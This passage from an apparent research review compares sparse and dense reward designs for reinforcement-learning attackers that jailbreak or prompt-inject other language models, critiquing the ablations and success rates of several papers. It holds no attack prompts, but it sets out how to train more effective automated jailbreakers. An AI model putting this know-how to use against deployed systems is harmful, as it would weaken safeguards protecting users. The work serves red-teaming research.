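Second, training restarts from the pretrained model for each task and stops at the first successful attack that also completes the user's request, so the attacker gets almost no chance to learn from a full success. Until then, the version without the preference score can learn only from differences in utility and from attacks that work but leave the user's request incomplete. The ablation compares how well the two rewards help an attacker find a first full success within 260 tests. It doesn't test which reward would train the better attacker once successes were frequent.

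### A judge's score added to a verifiable reward

*David vs. Goliath* (2026) has a cleaner sparse condition. It trains an attacker to jailbreak another agent, and the environment checks whether the attack worked. In the full reward, a 32-billion-parameter judge model also scores the coherence of the attacker's strategy from 0 to 1, whether or not the attack succeeds. The ablation sets this score to 0 throughout training and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, including penalties for quitting and refusing. Because these penalties multiply the reward, failed attempts apparently earned nothing without the judge's score.

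Both runs improved quickly at first, so the sparse reward clearly produced a signal. The run without the judge's score levelled off earlier and lower:

| Measure | Without judge's score | With judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.5% | 67.0% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 63.6% | 80.4% |
| Refusal rate | 14.9% | 10.0% |

The gap is twice as large for ten attempts as for the overall success rate. If the success rate refers to single attempts on the same tasks, the attacker trained without the judge's score succeeded about 92% of the time on tasks it solved at least once (58.5 / 63.6), and it never solved the other 36%. The attacker trained with the score succeeded about 83% of the time on tasks it solved at least once, and only about 20% of tasks went unsolved. The sparse-reward attacker therefore almost always succeeded or almost always failed on any given task. If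 the training tasks showed the same pattern, few groups would still have been informative, even with an average success rate near 60%. That would explain why learning levelled off, though the paper doesn't report how many groups were informative.

This result suggests that a dense reward can help after learning has started. But the ablation reports only one run of each version, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs. The judge's scores also reflect its own knowledge of what a coherent strategy looks like, and scoring every attempt with a 32-billion-parameter model takes computation that the sparse run didn't need.

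### Papers that never test a sparse reward

Other researchers argue that dense rewards help attackers but don't train an attacker without them for comparison. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce AdvGRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. It trains an attacker and then a defender with several graded rewards. A judge scores the target's reply for relevance, harm and detail, as well as the attacker's prompt and, for reasoning models, its reasoning. The researchers say the prompt and reasoning scores provide useful credit even when the attack reward is sparse early in training.

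One of its attackers, Qwen3.5-9B, did start near zero, succeeding against GPT-4.1 on 0% of prompts from one benchmark and 0.5% from another. Training raised these figures to 79.1% and 71.0%. The model initially struggled partly because it recognised the task as adversarial and held back, which the score for its reasoning directly penalised. This penalty could plausibly help a model escape a collapse, but without a binary run we can't tell whether the extra scores were necessary. A binary run would have been easy to justify for another attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 15.8% on the first benchmark. At that rate, about three-quarters of groups of eight would be informative if all tasks were equally hard.

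In their ablation, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three parts of the training method one at a time: separate reward normalization, slower alternation between attacker and defender, and the attacker's early training. They measured how safe the defender was each time, but not how well the attacker learned.

Belaire and colleagues come closer, because they vary how their attacker's reward reaches individual tokens. They compared their masking method with a simpler version that ignores interactions between tokens, with equal credit for every token, and with credit that shrinks towards the start of the message. The full method earned the highest reward in training. All four versions spread a graded score from a judge, so the experiment tests the timing of credit, not how finely the reward is graded. The results are also reported as reward curves, without an independent success rate.

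The weakest evidence comes from *A Collaborative Multi-Agent Framework for Jailbreaking with RL-Based Dynamic Prompting*, by Ikramullah, Lee and colleagues. Their judge rates each attempt for success, stealth, novelty, efficiency and impact, and they credit these dense ratings with stabilising training. They copied the figures for earlier methods with sparser rewards from other papers, which used a different set of harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, they report 94.3% on JailbreakBench, against 74.8% for RLBreaker on AdvBench. On Llama-3, both rates are 72.4%. The two systems also use different learning algorithms and ways of rewriting prompts, so the gap on Mistral-7B can't be attributed to the reward. Ikramullah and colleagues leave an ablation of the reward to future work.

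*Climbing the Hill* contains an unintended comparison between RL-Hammer's graded reward and PISmith's binary one. The result is uninformative because both methods scored zero, and their training also differs in ways other than the reward.

### The cases side by side

None of these comparisons meets every condition for a valid test of reward density. *David vs. Goliath* comes closest to testing learning from a reward that already works, but it needs more runs and a control for the judge's knowledge. The RL-jailbreaking study has five seeds and equal information, but its success measure favours one of the rewards. AutoInject checks success independently, but it mostly tests the search for a first success.

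| Case | Success with sparser reward | Success with denser reward | Did the sparser runs earn rewards? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-jailbreaking, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | 32.4%, 31.4% | 36.8%, 35.2% | Yes | A small dense lead, possibly chance on the 1B model |
| RL-jailbreaking, Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya | 63.1%, 59.2% | 46.4%, 49.4% | Yes | This dense reward can do worse, on a measure close to the sparse reward |
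| RL-jailbreaking with safeguards | Lower in every pairing | Higher in every pairing | Not reported | Dense does better within 10,000 steps, for unknown reasons |
| AutoInject, easier target | 95.1% | 97.7% | Yes | Little room for a difference |
| AutoInject, harder target | 25.0% | 36.6% | On some tasks | The preference score helps find a first success |
| *David vs. Goliath* | 58.5% | 67.0% | Yes | A judge's score may help after learning has started |
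| AdvGRPO | Not tested | 71.0–79.1% from a start near zero | No sparse run | Graded rewards can train an attacker that starts near zero |
| Belaire and colleagues | Not tested | Curves only | No sparse run | How credit is divided among tokens affects the training reward |
| Ikramullah and colleagues | Copied from other papers | 72.4–95.5% on three main targets | No sparse run | Nothing about density |
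| *Climbing the Hill*, direct training | 0% | 0% with RL-Hammer | Not reported | Neither method succeeded on these targets |
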